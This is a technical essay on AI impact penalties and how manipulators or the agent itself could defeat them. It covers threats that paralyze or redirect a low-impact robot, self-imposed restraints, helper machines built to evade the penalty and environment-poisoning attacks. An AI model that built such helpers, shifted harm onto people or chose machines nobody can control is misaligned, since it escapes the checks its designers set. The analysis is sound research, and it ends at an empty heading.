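Turner wanted a rule for picking out the effects the agent is responsible for. He treated effects as items on a list, such as "vase moved" and "vase broken". He assumed that the agent could predict everything and knew which things around it made their own choices. Let E(H, M) be the list of effects, immediate and delayed, when a person follows plan H and the agent follows plan M. A minus sign between two lists removes from the first anything that is also on the second.

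If each side acts only once, the simple comparison with inaction is enough:

E(H, M) − E(H, no-op)

Turner illustrated this with two buttons, one of which razes a city for a gain of 0.001 utility. Pressing it adds a razed city to the list, and the agent is penalized only for that, because the person has no chance to react.

Over several turns, the person can react. Suppose the agent presses a button and the person, having seen this, presses another that floods the basement. The person would have left that button alone if the agent had done nothing, so the simple rule charges the agent for the flood. Turner's second rule has the person behave in the comparison world as if they had watched the agent act:

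E(H, M) − E(H*, no-op)

Here H* is what the person would do after seeing the agent carry out M. The flood is now on both lists, so it cancels out.

This works only if earlier actions don't change what is possible later. In the vase example, the person can break the vase only because the agent has already pushed it. In the comparison world, the person makes the same move but the vase isn't there, so nothing breaks and the agent is again penalized for the breakage.

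Turner's third rule goes turn by turn. At each turn, the agent compares following its plan through that turn with stopping one turn earlier. In the same notation, his description amounts to:

E(H, M) ∩ ⋃ₜ [E(Hₜ, Mₜ) − E(Hₜ, Mₜ₋₁)]

Hₜ and Mₜ are the two plans up to turn t, followed by doing nothing, and ⋃ collects the results from every turn. At turn 1, the agent pushes the vase and is penalized for moving it. At turn 2, the person breaks it. The agent has already pushed the vase in both versions of turn 2, so the breakage cancels out.

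The ∩ keeps only effects that actually happen. Without it, an agent that pushed a vase off a table and then caught it would be penalized for breaking it, because the vase breaks in the simulation where the agent stops after the push. The number of simulations grows with the number of turns, but not with the number of people.

### How large a threat has to be

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 for a trip, with λ = 4. The trip unavoidably adds 0.5 to the deviation, and the penalty applies once, at the end, so the robot nets 8. The trader from the storeroom announces that he will break n of the manager's vases if the robot leaves its dock. Each broken vase adds 1 to the deviation, and the robot believes with probability p that he means it. Under the simple comparison with inaction, leaving scores

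10 − 4 × (0.5 + pn) = 8 − 4pn

and staying scores 0. In general, if r is the reward and d the deviation the agent causes itself, the threat stops the agent when

n > (r − λd) / (λp)

which here is 2/p.

The trader needs fewer vases to steer the robot than to paralyze it. Suppose the robot can deliver to his rival for 10 or to him for 6, and he threatens to break vases only if it delivers to the rival. His threat then has to outweigh a difference of 4 instead of 8, so n only has to exceed 1/p.

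| Robot's belief that the threat is real | Vases needed to keep it in the dock | Vases needed to redirect it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 11 |

The more heavily the designer penalizes impact, the smaller the threat can be. At λ = 1, the trader would have to threaten ten vases to keep the robot in its dock, but at λ = 8, threatening one vase is enough.

As with the wine glasses, the robot is vulnerable to this threat under all three baselines. But if the trader waits a step before breaking anything, the threat works under the stepwise baseline only if a rollout predicts his response.

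Under AUP, threatening to cut the robot's power would work better than threatening the vases. AUP penalizes only changes in what the agent itself could achieve, so the robot may not be penalized for harm to vases that none of its auxiliary goals involve. If its estimates account for the trader cutting its power, leaving the dock reduces the attainable value of every auxiliary goal to 0, for a deviation of 1. Even then, ignoring the robot's other effects, the threat stops it only if λp is greater than the task reward.

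A threat that works takes the trader very little effort. He had to put real glasses on the floor to paralyze the robot with wine glasses, but here the robot stays in its dock, so he never has to break a vase. The robot does have to believe him, though, and it might not. Once the robot has left, breaking the vases gains him nothing that day and could get him into trouble, so a robot that took this into account would set p low.

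The trader could fix that by carrying out the threat once. Suppose the robot's model assumes that one in ten people who make such threats always carry them out and the rest never do. Leaving under a threat to three vases scores 8 − 1.2 = 6.8, so the robot leaves. The trader then breaks the vases, which shows that he is one of those who always carry out their threats. From then on, leaving under the same threat scores 8 − 12 = −4, so the robot stays in its dock and he doesn't have to break any more vases.

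He can also make the threat bigger, since a bigger threat takes no more effort to make. Even if p is only 0.01, threatening 201 vases is enough. The robot can resist this if its belief in a threat falls fast enough as the threat grows, or if the deviation measure has a ceiling, as undiscounted relative reachability does.

### Leaving other people's choices out of the penalty

Turner's third rule makes the trader's threat ineffective. He breaks the vases after the robot has left, so the breakage cancels out, as the person's did in the original example. The robot is penalized only for its own 0.5 and scores 8 however many vases he threatens to break. If he knows this, he has no reason to make the threat.

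But the rule also leaves out harm that the agent gets other people to do. Suppose the rival's cabinet blocks a shortcut that would gain the robot an extra 3. Smashing the cabinet adds 1 to the deviation and loses the robot 4, so the robot leaves it alone. If persuading a porter to smash it loses the robot only 1, the smashing counts as the porter's choice and the robot gains 2 overall. Turner recognized that his agent could avoid penalties by making people do its "dirty work", by threatening them or coercing them more directly.

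Whoever directs the robot can also get around the low-impact penalty by having someone else do the damage. The trader could have the robot falsely tell the porter that the manager wants the cabinet destroyed. The penalty would stop the robot from destroying the cabinet but not from delivering the message.

The rule also requires the agent to know who or what is making choices. Turner admitted that this would be hard to do reliably. The trader could run a wire from the dock gate to the shelf, so that the vases fall when the robot leaves. No person reacts to the robot, so the rule penalizes it for every vase. The wire also solves his credibility problem, because the robot can see that the vases will fall.

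Krakovna suggested that the rule should cover anything in the environment that reacts to the agent, not just people. That would remove the penalty for damage done by the wire, but also for damage done by a conveyor belt. The robot could put the rival's vase on a belt that leads to a crusher and be penalized only for moving it. She raised a similar case, and observed that putting a vase on a belt is harmless if the belt leads to the next stage of a vase factory. To tell the two cases apart, the agent needs accurate causal information about each task, which she thought was a demanding requirement.

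### Where Turner and Krakovna placed the trade-off

Turner concluded that impact measures lie on a continuum. At one end, the agent is responsible for all the consequences of its actions, including how people respond, so it has a reason to stop them from doing anything. At the other end, it is responsible only for what it does itself, an approach that assumes nobody can corrupt the people around it.

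The first problem arises even when nobody intends harm. A commenter suggested to Turner that an AI told to cure cancer with minimal side effects might find a cure and keep it secret, because people would use it. Turner agreed that this could happen but thought worse failures were more likely.

Krakovna agreed that leaving out human reactions gives the agent a reason to manipulate people. But she doubted that counting them would lead it to hold people in stasis, since that would also be a large effect. She thought it might instead lead the agent to avoid undue influence on people, which would be good. She saw the trade-off as one between offsetting and manipulation. A stepwise comparison avoids offsetting but rewards the agent for acting through people, while comparing with inaction from the start removes that reward but encourages offsetting. She wondered whether some combination of the two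 could avoid both problems.

Who is right about stasis depends on how much impact it takes to restrain someone. Suppose the robot can bolt the trader's door before it leaves, which lowers its reward by 1 and adds 0.5 to its deviation. If the trader threatens three vases, bolting the door and making the delivery scores 10 − 1 − 4 = 5, so the robot does both. If locking a person in counted as a deviation of 3, the same plan would score −5 and the robot would stay in its dock. The calculation is the same for an innocent person who the robot expects will move three things after the delivery.

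In an experiment with no adversary, an agent gave up points to restrain another agent. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, rewarded an agent partly for how well others did, with a separate weight for each. In one small grid world, three agents were heading for an exit, and the shortest path ran through the second agent's garden. The second agent lost 20 points whenever someone walked through it. When the first agent gave those losses a weight of 1, it walked around the garden. When it gave them a weight of 10, it also gave up 50 points to build a fence, which forced the third agent to take the longer route too.

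At that weight, each trespass reduced the first agent's reward by 200, far more than building the fence did, so the agent gained by stopping somebody else from trespassing. This supports Turner's worry, although the agent had no penalty for restraining others beyond the reward it lost by building the fence. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assumed that the others followed fixed policies, so nobody in the test could exploit the agent's concern. An owner who could exaggerate how much trespassing upset him might get the agent to build a fence.

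Krakovna later argued that the stepwise baseline with rollouts avoids part of the problem. Once the agent has acted, the baseline includes people's reactions, so the agent has no further reason to prevent them. Before it acts, the rollout includes those reactions, so the agent prefers actions that lead people to change less. Krakovna considered this desirable, but Turner worried that the agent might constrain people in advance as tightly as it could.

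This compromise doesn't weaken the trader's threat. The robot loses 12 for the three vases the moment it leaves the dock, which is when it has to decide. Krakovna and colleagues later recommended the initial inaction baseline, which fits the trade-off Krakovna had described but also counts the trader's response in full.

### Sharing the responsibility

Turner became more doubtful that a concise rule could avoid difficult value judgments. He asked how such a rule could distinguish an agent that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from one that does something ordinary, after which the person decides to break it. He suspected that a solution, if one existed, might use some equivalent of the Shapley value.

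The Shapley value is a way of dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. Imagine that the participants join one at a time in a random order, and that each is responsible for whatever changes when they join. A participant's share is the average over all possible orders:

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

Here m is the number of participants, v(S) is the damage when only the group S takes part, and the sum runs over every group S that doesn't include participant j.

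Neither the robot nor the trader breaks any vases alone. The damage happens when the second of them joins, whichever that is, so each is responsible for half. A threat to break three vases now adds only 1.5 to the robot's deviation. Leaving scores 8 − 6 = 2, so the robot goes to work. The trader has to threaten to break five vases to stop it.

But he can raise the robot's share by recruiting other people. Suppose he brings in eight friends, any one of whom would break all the vases if the others didn't. The robot now completes the damage unless it happens to join first, so its share is 9/10. Three vases add 2.7 to its deviation, leaving scores −2.8, and the original threat works again. An agent that wants harm done can lower its own share in a similar way. If it arranges for nine porters to help it smash a cabinet, and the job needs all ten of them, the agent's share is only 1/10, so it loses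 0.4 instead of 4.

An agent that loses points according to its Shapley share of the blame might also score higher by performing worse. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) examines how to divide blame when a team does worse than it could have. It shows that the Shapley value can give an agent more blame after it switches to a policy that improves the team's result. It also proves that no method can rule this out if the shares must add up to the whole, equal contributors must get equal shares, and those who contribute nothing must get no blame.

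Their work concerns agents that cooperate. So does *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024), which deals with side effects that robots cause jointly. Neither is designed to handle someone who joins to increase another participant's share.

Another approach is to ask how an effect came about. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) estimates what a different action would have changed in a past episode, and separates the effect that passes through agents' later choices from the effect that passes through the environment. In one simulation, a clinician and an AI assistant failed to treat a patient with sepsis. If the clinician had overridden the AI at one particular step, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. About 46% of this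 effect came from how the two would have acted afterward, and the rest from changes in the patient's condition.

They suggest that the clinician might deserve only 73.5% of the blame, because clinicians may not be able to predict how the AI will respond. In the storeroom example, this standard would help the trader. Although all of the damage depends on his choice, he has told the robot exactly what he will do, so the robot can predict it.

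The method also requires a causal model of the environment and everyone in it. Models that fit the same observations can give different predictions of what would have happened otherwise, so the method needs further assumptions about how chance works, which the paper acknowledges are often false in practice. The Shapley calculation requires similar knowledge, because the robot has to estimate what each possible group would have done.

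### Giving the outsider something harmless to threaten

*Towards a New Impact Measure* led to the blackmail remark about the scrambler. A separate proposal, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, deals directly with threats but not with impact penalties. It suggests giving an agent an extra, pointless goal, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If the agent cares enough about this goal, anyone who wants something from it has reason to threaten to make the sphere rather than to hurt people, and carrying out that threat would harm nobody.

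In the storeroom, the designer could add a heavy penalty for an odd pattern of tiles on the floor. The trader would then threaten to lay tiles instead of breaking vases, but the robot would still stay in its dock. This limitation is acknowledged in the proposal, under which the agent can still lose resources to extortion.

Most of a paralyzed agent's losses come from giving in. Suppose the robot gives in on 19 shifts out of 20, and on the remaining shift the trader breaks three vases. The robot loses 19 × 8 = 152 by giving in, while the broken vases count for only 12. A surrogate goal would prevent only the loss of 12. It would matter more if the trader were threatening people's lives.

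The tiles cannot even save the vases unless the trader believes that the robot cares about the tiles. Once it does, it has a reason to keep this secret, because the news attracts threats, so it is easier to announce the change beforehand. Laying the tiles should also be about as difficult and risky as breaking vases. If it is easier, the trader will make more threats, and if it is harder, he may go back to the vases. The designer has to maintain this balance as prices and laws change.

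He could also threaten both at once. The proposed answer is to make the surrogate penalty grow without limit, so that anyone who wants a bigger threat can add more tiles. This conflicts with capping the deviation measure, which was one way to protect the robot from enormous threats.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an agent able to change its goals might replace the sphere with something else, then replace that too, and continue indefinitely. The agent could commit itself to keeping the first replacement, though it is unclear how best to do this. A penalty that only the designer can change avoids this problem.

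### Ignoring threats, and recognizing them

The robot could instead adopt a policy of ignoring threatened harm. With three vases at stake, this changes its choice only when p is above 2/3, because below that it would go to work anyway. If the trader is certain to carry out the threat, ignoring it scores −4 that day, compared with 0 for staying in the dock.

Ignoring the threat can be worthwhile despite the loss if it discourages the trader. Suppose he would repeat a successful threat every day for ten days. A robot that always gives in scores 0 in total. If the robot ignores him and he stops after breaking three vases on each of the first two days, it scores −8 for those days and 64 for the other eight, or 56 in total. If he never stops, it scores −40. To choose a policy, the designer therefore needs to know how the trader will respond to it, as well as whether he means today's threat.

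*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* warns that committing not to give in could make things worse, because people who rely on threats may punish an agent for committing, to discourage others from doing the same. The punishment would target what the agent originally cared about. This objection isn't decisive, but it may be a reason to set up the surrogate goal before committing, so that any punishment falls on the tiles.

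A robot that ignores threats, or has a surrogate goal that takes effect only under threat, has to recognize threats. Suppose the manager tells the robot that if it leaves by the north gate, a startled forklift driver will swerve and knock over three vases. The predicted damage and its probability could be the same as in the trader's threat, but the robot should heed this warning and use another gate.

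One possible test is whether the harm would still happen if everyone knew the robot would take no notice. The forklift driver would still swerve, but the trader would have no reason to break the vases. To apply this test, the robot needs to know why people do things, which an inaction rollout doesn't require. The trader could also get around the test with his wire, because once the wire is in place, the vases will fall whatever anyone expects the robot to do. The robot would then have to find out who put the wire there and why.

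The test also rejects legitimate deterrents. Suppose the manager says she will lock the robot in a cupboard for a week if it enters the laboratory. She has no use for a locked-up robot and says this only to keep it out, so the test classifies her statement as a threat. A robot that ignores threats would disregard the penalty and might go in. To treat her differently from the trader, the robot has to know that she, unlike him, is entitled to set rules for it.

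## Restraints and helpers that lower the penalty but not the harm

An agent can sometimes lower its penalty by changing what it is able to do, without changing its effect on the world. Stuart Armstrong made two arguments for this in 2020. In the first, an agent accepts a loss to limit its later choices, and in the second, it stands idle while another machine does the work. He worked both out on paper in small grid worlds with no adversary. The trader's offers below are invented, but they follow from Armstrong's definitions.

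### Paying to give up a direction

A robot on a grid can move north, east, south or west, or take the no-op. It earns r the first time it stands on a blue button, and each step on the way multiplies that reward by a discount γ. The penalty is a simple form of AUP with one auxiliary goal, worth p the first time the robot stands on a red button (p already includes λ). From n steps away from the red button, the most the robot can expect from that goal is pγⁿ. Under the stepwise baseline, moving from n steps away to m steps away has a penalty of p|γⁿ − γᵐ|.

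The short route to the blue button takes eight steps. It starts seven steps from the red button, comes within three steps of it and then moves away, so its penalties add up to 2p(γ³ − γ⁷). The long route takes 46 steps and goes as far as 30 steps from the red button, so its penalties add up to 2p(γ⁷ − γ³⁰).

Armstrong then let the robot, as a free action, ban itself from moving south for the next n turns, where n is above 30. The red button lies to the south, so the quickest way to reach it is now to wait three squares north of it until the ban ends, then move south three times. Accepting the ban has a one-time penalty of p(γ⁷ − γⁿ⁺³). After that, walking to the blue button doesn't change how soon the robot could reach the red one, so the walk has no penalty.

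The table uses invented values of r = 100, p = 20, γ = 0.8 and n = 31. Like Armstrong's formulas, it discounts the reward but not the penalties.

| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | 16.8 | 12.1 | 4.7 |
| Long route | 0.0 | 8.3 | −8.3 |
| Give up moving south, then short route | 16.8 | 4.2 | 12.6 |

The robot takes the same eight steps with or without the ban. People usually bind their future selves to prevent something they might otherwise do, but this robot would not have gone to the red button anyway. Armstrong pointed out that it is constraining its counterfactual actions, the ones it could have taken but wouldn't.

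He calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up reward now to limit its choices later. Such an agent is vulnerable to a money pump, in which someone takes reward from it and gives nothing useful in return.

Suppose the robot can't block itself, but the trader from the storeroom owns a clamp that keeps the robot from driving south. The robot would pay him up to 7.9 for it, the difference between 12.6 and 4.7. If he charges 7, the robot still improves its own score, but its owner gets the same trip and is 7 worse off. The clamp releases after 31 turns, so the trader can sell it again for the next trip.

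The trader can also raise the price by moving the red button two squares closer to the route. The short route then scores −2.1, so the robot won't leave without the clamp. With the clamp, it scores 10.2, and the trader can charge almost all of that. To do this, he has to know the auxiliary goal.

The discount factor γ matters more than Armstrong's account suggests. He wrote that the ban beats both routes, but a ban of more than 30 turns does so only when γ is below about 0.91. Above that, the robot loses more by putting the red button out of reach for so long than it saves on the walk. A ban of 12 turns is just long enough to remove the penalty from the walk, and it beats the short route at any γ below 1. But the saving shrinks quickly, from 8.6 at γ = 0.8 to 0.09 at γ = 0.99, so a robot that cares about the distant future gains little from the ban.

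Changing the baseline doesn't remove the problem. With the starting-state or initial inaction baseline, the comparison robot stays seven steps from the red button, so the real robot gets a penalty of p|γ⁷ − γⁿ| for each turn it spends n steps away. The short route now scores −4.1. A restraint that kept the red button exactly seven turns away throughout would remove the whole penalty, and the robot would give up as much as 16.8 in reward to have it.

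### Whether the restraint is part of the world

Rohin Shah replied that AUP produces a Markovian reward, which normally makes an agent time-consistent. Armstrong's result differs because he treats the ban as outside the environment, even though it affects the penalty. If the designer put the ban inside the model, each state would have to record whether the robot could go south. The agent would then be maximizing an ordinary reward that depends on whether somebody has restricted its actions. Shah thought this was another way of stating the problem, since designers don't want the reward to depend on that.

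Armstrong's follow-up looked for the cause. He wrote the penalty in general form as

f(μ, A, s, s′)

where μ is the environment, A the set of actions available to the agent, s the current state and s′ the baseline state. One suspect was the stepwise baseline, because it resets every turn. The other was A, which enters AUP because the measure asks for the best the agent could do on each auxiliary goal. He concluded that A was to blame. If f doesn't depend on A, the penalty is a function of states alone, even with a stepwise baseline, and the agent gains nothing by restricting itself.

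He then qualified this in the same way as Shah. A designer can leave A unchanged and define a new state in which the command to go south does nothing. The agent is then technically consistent, because it doesn't limit its future choices but only puts itself in a state where one of them has no effect. The robot pays the trader the same amount for the clamp under either description.

Another reply was that the trick depends on who calculates the penalty. If a separate system calculated it as if the robot always had its full set of actions, the clamp would not lower the penalty. If that system instead updated its list of actions when the robot reported a change, the robot could report that it would never do anything with a high penalty, and the trader would need only a convincing certificate instead of a clamp.

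Never updating the list would stop him, but it would also hide real losses of ability, such as those from a shutdown. If the system assumed the agent could always act, the agent could avoid shutdown without a penalty.

### A button, a door and a second robot

A second machine can restrain the first more precisely than a ban on moving south, because it can respond to what the first machine does. Armstrong developed this argument in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, which uses a new grid.

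Here the agent earns 1, discounted by γ per turn, the first time any robot stands on a blue button. A door just west of the button lets robots pass only eastward. The penalty again tracks how soon the agent could get a red button pressed. The agent starts eight turns away from the red button, so its value for that goal is γ⁸. Three parts lie next to the agent, which can assemble them into a helper with the same abilities.

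The stepwise baseline never penalizes doing nothing, so once the helper exists, the agent can stay idle forever while the helper does anything at all. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, an earlier part of Armstrong's series, concludes that a helper defeats every impact measure under this baseline. The helper only has to ensure that the agent can always take the no-op. If the environment is partly random, the actual state may differ from the baseline even when the agent is idle, but the penalty then partly measures randomness.

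That leaves the penalties for building the helper, and in this grid there are none:

1. The agent assembles the helper without legs. The agent's quickest way to get the red button pressed is still to walk there, so its value for that goal stays the same.
2. It programs the helper to do nothing for two turns and whatever it likes after that. The agent's route is no longer or shorter than before.
3. It attaches the legs and switches the helper on. Because of the two idle turns, the agent could still reach the red button first, so its value again stays the same.

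The agent then stops moving, and two turns later the helper no longer adds to the penalty. The helper changes both sides of the comparison equally, and AUP penalizes only the difference, as a commenter noted under *In theory*, another post in the series.

In less convenient worlds, building would use up time and materials, and the helper would have to make up for whatever the agent lost. Armstrong admitted that a long list of auxiliary goals would impose many more conditions, but he expected a capable helper to meet many of them at once. The penalty also only has to be lower than for other ways of doing the task, not zero.

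### What the forecasts add

Inaction rollouts are meant to catch delayed effects like these. A commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argued that they fail in Armstrong's grid because the auxiliary goal rewards only the agent's own press of the red button, and the helper never goes to the button. A designer could choose goals that the helper is bound to affect, such as reaching any state other than the one before the helper existed. The forecast stays in that state if the agent does nothing but leaves it once the agent has built a helper, so the agent is penalized.

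The answer was that rollouts help only by turning the stepwise baseline into an initial inaction baseline that starts when the helper does. Creating the helper may also still carry a smaller penalty than any useful alternative. The commenter agreed that a helper could lower the agent's total penalty in this way. On a winding road, an agent with rollouts can receive a penalty at every bend, because doing nothing would cause a crash. If a helper is driving, the steering happens by default. Suppose there are ten bends with a penalty of 2 each, and creating the helper has a penalty of 5. Letting the helper drive lowers the agent's total penalty from 20 to 5, even though the car follows the same road.

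Rollouts also have to use the same policy as the baseline. Suppose the baseline uses the no-op, but the rollouts predict what happens if the agent follows some other policy, such as careful driving. Armstrong's helper can then protect the agent's abilities as long as the agent follows that policy, and act freely otherwise. Every forecast shows a well-behaved helper, but in reality the agent stands still, so the helper is unrestrained. If the designer uses inaction for both, the helper can't tell the forecast from reality, and this trick fails. A designer who replaced the no-op with a safe driving policy, as researchers have suggested for cars, would therefore have to replace it in both the baseline and the rollouts.

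### Giving up control of the helper

Under the initial inaction baseline, doing nothing is no longer enough, because the comparison world has no helper. The result then depends on whether the measure counts gains in ability, losses or both.

Suppose the penalty counts only gains. In Armstrong's grid, the agent gets a penalty whenever it comes within eight steps of the red button, which rules out the short corridor. Its best route without a penalty takes 28 turns. A helper could go straight through in nine, so building one is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 turns.

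The helper can use the short corridor because the measure is based on how soon *the agent* could get the red button pressed. When the helper is one square from the button, the agent is still eight turns away. This works only if the agent has given up control. If the helper would obey a shout of "go south", the agent could get the button pressed in one turn, and the penalty would return. The agent also has to settle the helper's program early and make it hard to change, since a nearly finished helper that the agent could still reprogram would count as a gain in ability.

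The penalty still constrains the helper. If the helper headed for the red button, the agent could get the auxiliary reward just by waiting, so the agent's value for that goal would rise. But the penalty now prohibits only pressing the button, not being able to press it. In an earlier version of the example, the penalty was meant to keep the agent from gaining the ability to teleport, but the helper could gain that ability as long as it left the button alone.

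A measure that counts only losses is harder to get around. Armstrong changed the grid so that the red button was 15 turns away and the helper had no legs of its own. If the agent gave its legs to an independent helper, the agent could no longer reach the button, and its value would fall from γ¹⁵ to 0. It could give up its legs without a penalty only if the helper would still take orders and stayed close enough to carry out those orders in time.

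AUP counts both gains and losses, so the helper has to keep the agent's abilities at the level of the baseline. Armstrong compared this to a limit on how much cash a person may carry, which the person can meet by spending the cash and keeping a bank card. In an *Appendix* to the series, he added that a powerful helper has many ways to hold the agent's expected rewards steady, such as promising to do something if the agent ever asks. The agent never asks, but the promise still counts toward what the agent could achieve. In the extreme case, the helper does whatever it wants while keeping the agent in a box.

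The designer might try to add the helper's abilities to the agent's. Armstrong objected that this requires defining a helper, which he thought was very hard. The agent could get the same result by rolling a boulder past the red button, and it makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south.

### Measures of ability and measures of the world

Naiff and Goel call a measure indexical if it compares what the agent itself can attain in the actual world with what it can attain in the baseline. AUP and relative reachability are indexical. A non-indexical measure compares facts about the world, regardless of who caused them. Armstrong's example is "twenty billion questions", a list he and Levinstein proposed of coarse variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka.

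The table gives Armstrong's conclusions about whether the penalty still works once there is a helper. The stepwise column assumes no rollouts.

| Measure | Stepwise inaction | Initial inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Non-indexical, such as twenty billion questions | no | yes |
| Indexical, losses only, such as relative reachability | no | yes |
| Indexical, gains included, such as AUP | no | mostly not |

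With the initial inaction baseline, a non-indexical penalty is the same whether the agent or its helper moves the air over Dhaka. The starting-state baseline should give the same results, because the agent's later actions don't change it either, but it also brings back interference.

Relative reachability still works for a different reason. If a helper breaks a vase that nobody can mend, the agent can no longer reach any state with a whole vase, and it doesn't matter who broke it. A commenter on *Subagents and impact measures*, Armstrong's summary of the series, noted that relative reachability and AUP share a formal weakness, which is that a helper can gain abilities that aren't counted as the agent's. This weakness matters less for relative reachability, which is meant to preserve the agent's abilities rather than limit them.

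The same commenter warned that an agent in the real world minimizes changes in its *beliefs* about what it can reach. A helper that broke the vase in another room might therefore add nothing to the penalty, because the agent would still believe the vase was whole.

Non-indexical measures have their own gap, because they track the changes a helper has made but not its growing ability to make more. A helper could spend months acquiring tools and passwords while every listed variable stayed normal.

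### A helper supplied by someone else

Armstrong's agent has to be clever enough to design its helper. If an outsider supplies a finished helper, even a simple delivery robot could use it.

Suppose the robot again scores 8 for making a trip itself, with λ = 4. The trader leaves a machine with a switch beside the dock. If the robot presses the switch, the machine waits a moment and then delivers the box, smashing three cabinets that belong to the trader's rival on the way. This delivery is worth 11 to the robot because the box arrives sooner. The robot can predict all of this, and none of its auxiliary goals involve the cabinets.

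If d is the deviation that results from switching the machine on, the robot presses the switch when

11 − 4d > 8

| Baseline and measure | d | Score with the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, AUP, with or without rollouts | 0 | 11 |
| Stepwise, count of damaged objects, no rollouts | 0 | 11 |
| Stepwise, count of damaged objects, with rollouts | 3 | −1 |
| Initial inaction, AUP | 0 | 11 |
| Initial inaction, count of damaged objects, applied at the end | 3 | −1 |

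The robot therefore refuses only when the measure counts the damage itself and the comparison extends far enough into the future to include it. Even then, the trader can offer a better machine, and the robot would accept the loss of all three cabinets if the delivery were worth more than 20 to it.

The robot doesn't have to spend time assembling parts or writing a program to build this machine. Turner's intent verification would probably penalize the robot for buying the clamp, which doesn't bring the blue button any closer, but it wouldn't penalize the robot for pressing the switch, because that gets the box delivered.

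AUP can even make the robot prefer a machine that it can't control. Suppose the trader offers one machine that the robot can stop or redirect by radio and another that nobody can control after it starts. The radio would give the robot new abilities. If these add 0.5 to the deviation, the controllable machine scores 9 and the other scores 11. The robot therefore chooses the uncontrollable one, which is the opposite of what its designer would want.

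The designer could reward the robot only for boxes it carries itself. The robot would then earn nothing from the machine's deliveries, but the machine could still smash a cabinet that blocks a shortcut. If taking the shortcut adds 3 to the reward, a robot with a stepwise penalty and no rollouts would press the switch, stand idle while the machine worked, and then drive through the gap.

If the trader switches the machine on before the robot starts, a robot with either inaction baseline has no reason to stop it, just as the car had no reason to brake for the handcart after the handover.

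He could press the switch himself at any time, so he needs the robot only if it has something he lacks, such as a pass that opens the gate to the cabinets. This gives the designer some protection. If the robot had to hand over its only pass and couldn't do anything toward its auxiliary goals without it, the deviation under AUP would be 1. Switching the machine on would then score 7, and the robot would make the trip itself. The pass works like the legs in Armstrong's grid, except that the trader benefits if his machine can copy it. The robot then keeps the original, loses no abilities and lets the machine through the gate.

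## Experiments in which an attacker changes a learner's environment

The trader's tricks are hypothetical, and no published experiment appears to have tested an agent with an impact penalty against a manipulator. The gridworld tests with sushi and vases had no adversary. Neither did *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), where agents penalized for departing from the starting state destroyed newly generated patterns. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on other learning agents and from tests that put language-model agents in scenarios designed to make them err.

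### Forcing an agent to follow a chosen policy

In environment poisoning, an attacker alters an environment so that the agent adopts a policy of the attacker's choosing. Earlier attacks of this kind changed only rewards. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, added attacks on transitions, the probabilities that determine where each action leads. Their attacker wants a target policy π† to beat every other policy by a margin ε, and changes as little as possible to avoid detection:

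minimize ‖R̂ − R‖ subject to ρ(π†) ≥ ρ(π) + ε for every other policy π

Here R is the true reward function, R̂ the poisoned one, and ρ(π) the average reward per step that policy π earns in the poisoned environment. An attacker who poisons transitions instead minimizes the change to the transitions. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, but Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker only has to check policies that differ from the target policy in a single state.

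One version of the attack leaves the target policy's own rewards alone and lowers the others:

R̂(s, a) = R(s, a) − χ(s, a)

The deduction χ(s, a) is just large enough that switching to action a in state s no longer benefits the agent. Subtracting it from the reward has the same form as subtracting an impact penalty from a task reward. An outsider can therefore make the same deduction for a low-impact agent by raising the deviation of each unwanted action by χ/λ, without changing the reward signal. To keep the robot in its dock with ε = 0.1, the trader has to add 10.1/4, or just over 2.5, to the deviation, which again takes six wine glasses.

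Rakhsha and colleagues tested their attacks on a chain of four states, where the agent can go left or right and each move succeeds about nine times in ten. The target policy was always to go right. Reward attacks succeeded at every margin they tried, though larger margins required larger changes. Transition attacks became impossible above a margin of 0.85, and they can also fail when every state gives about the same reward, because it hardly matters where an action leads. An impact penalty weakens that protection because the agent values a room with broken vases less than one without, even if the task reward is the same in both.

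To show when a transition attack is possible, the researchers constructed one that picks the worst state for the agent and makes actions the attacker doesn't want more likely to lead there. The trader's wire from the dock gate to the shelf of vases works the same way.

The researchers also attacked an agent that learned as it acted. The attacker knew the true environment but not the agent's learning algorithm. The agent came to follow the target policy, and the average amount of interference fell toward zero because the attacker had to interfere only when the agent strayed from that policy. For the same reason, the trader rarely has to carry out a threat.

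Later work examined how much power an attacker needs. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) showed that reward poisoning cannot succeed when the change per step is below one threshold, and can succeed when it is above another. Attacks that respond to the agent's learning can succeed in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, while those that ignore it need exponentially many. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) showed that when rewards are bounded, an attacker who changes only rewards or only actions has no guarantee of success. An attacker who changes both can force any policy with a total amount of tampering that grows with the square root of the training time. A ceiling on the deviation measure limits the trader in a similar way, though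 the paper's proof doesn't cover that case.

None of these agents had an impact penalty or a baseline, and most of the attackers could rewrite the feedback during training, which is more access than the trader has. The closest match is the setting in Rakhsha and colleagues' work where the agent plans in an environment that somebody has already altered. Although the attack in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes place during training, it is closer in another respect, because the attacker works only through a second agent's behavior, much as the trader works through his own.

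An attacker may not need to be present in the learner's environment. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a malicious contributor to the shared datasets that developers use for training. If a low-impact agent learned the effects of the no-op from such a dataset, the contributor could alter the agent's baseline.

### False costs and false observations

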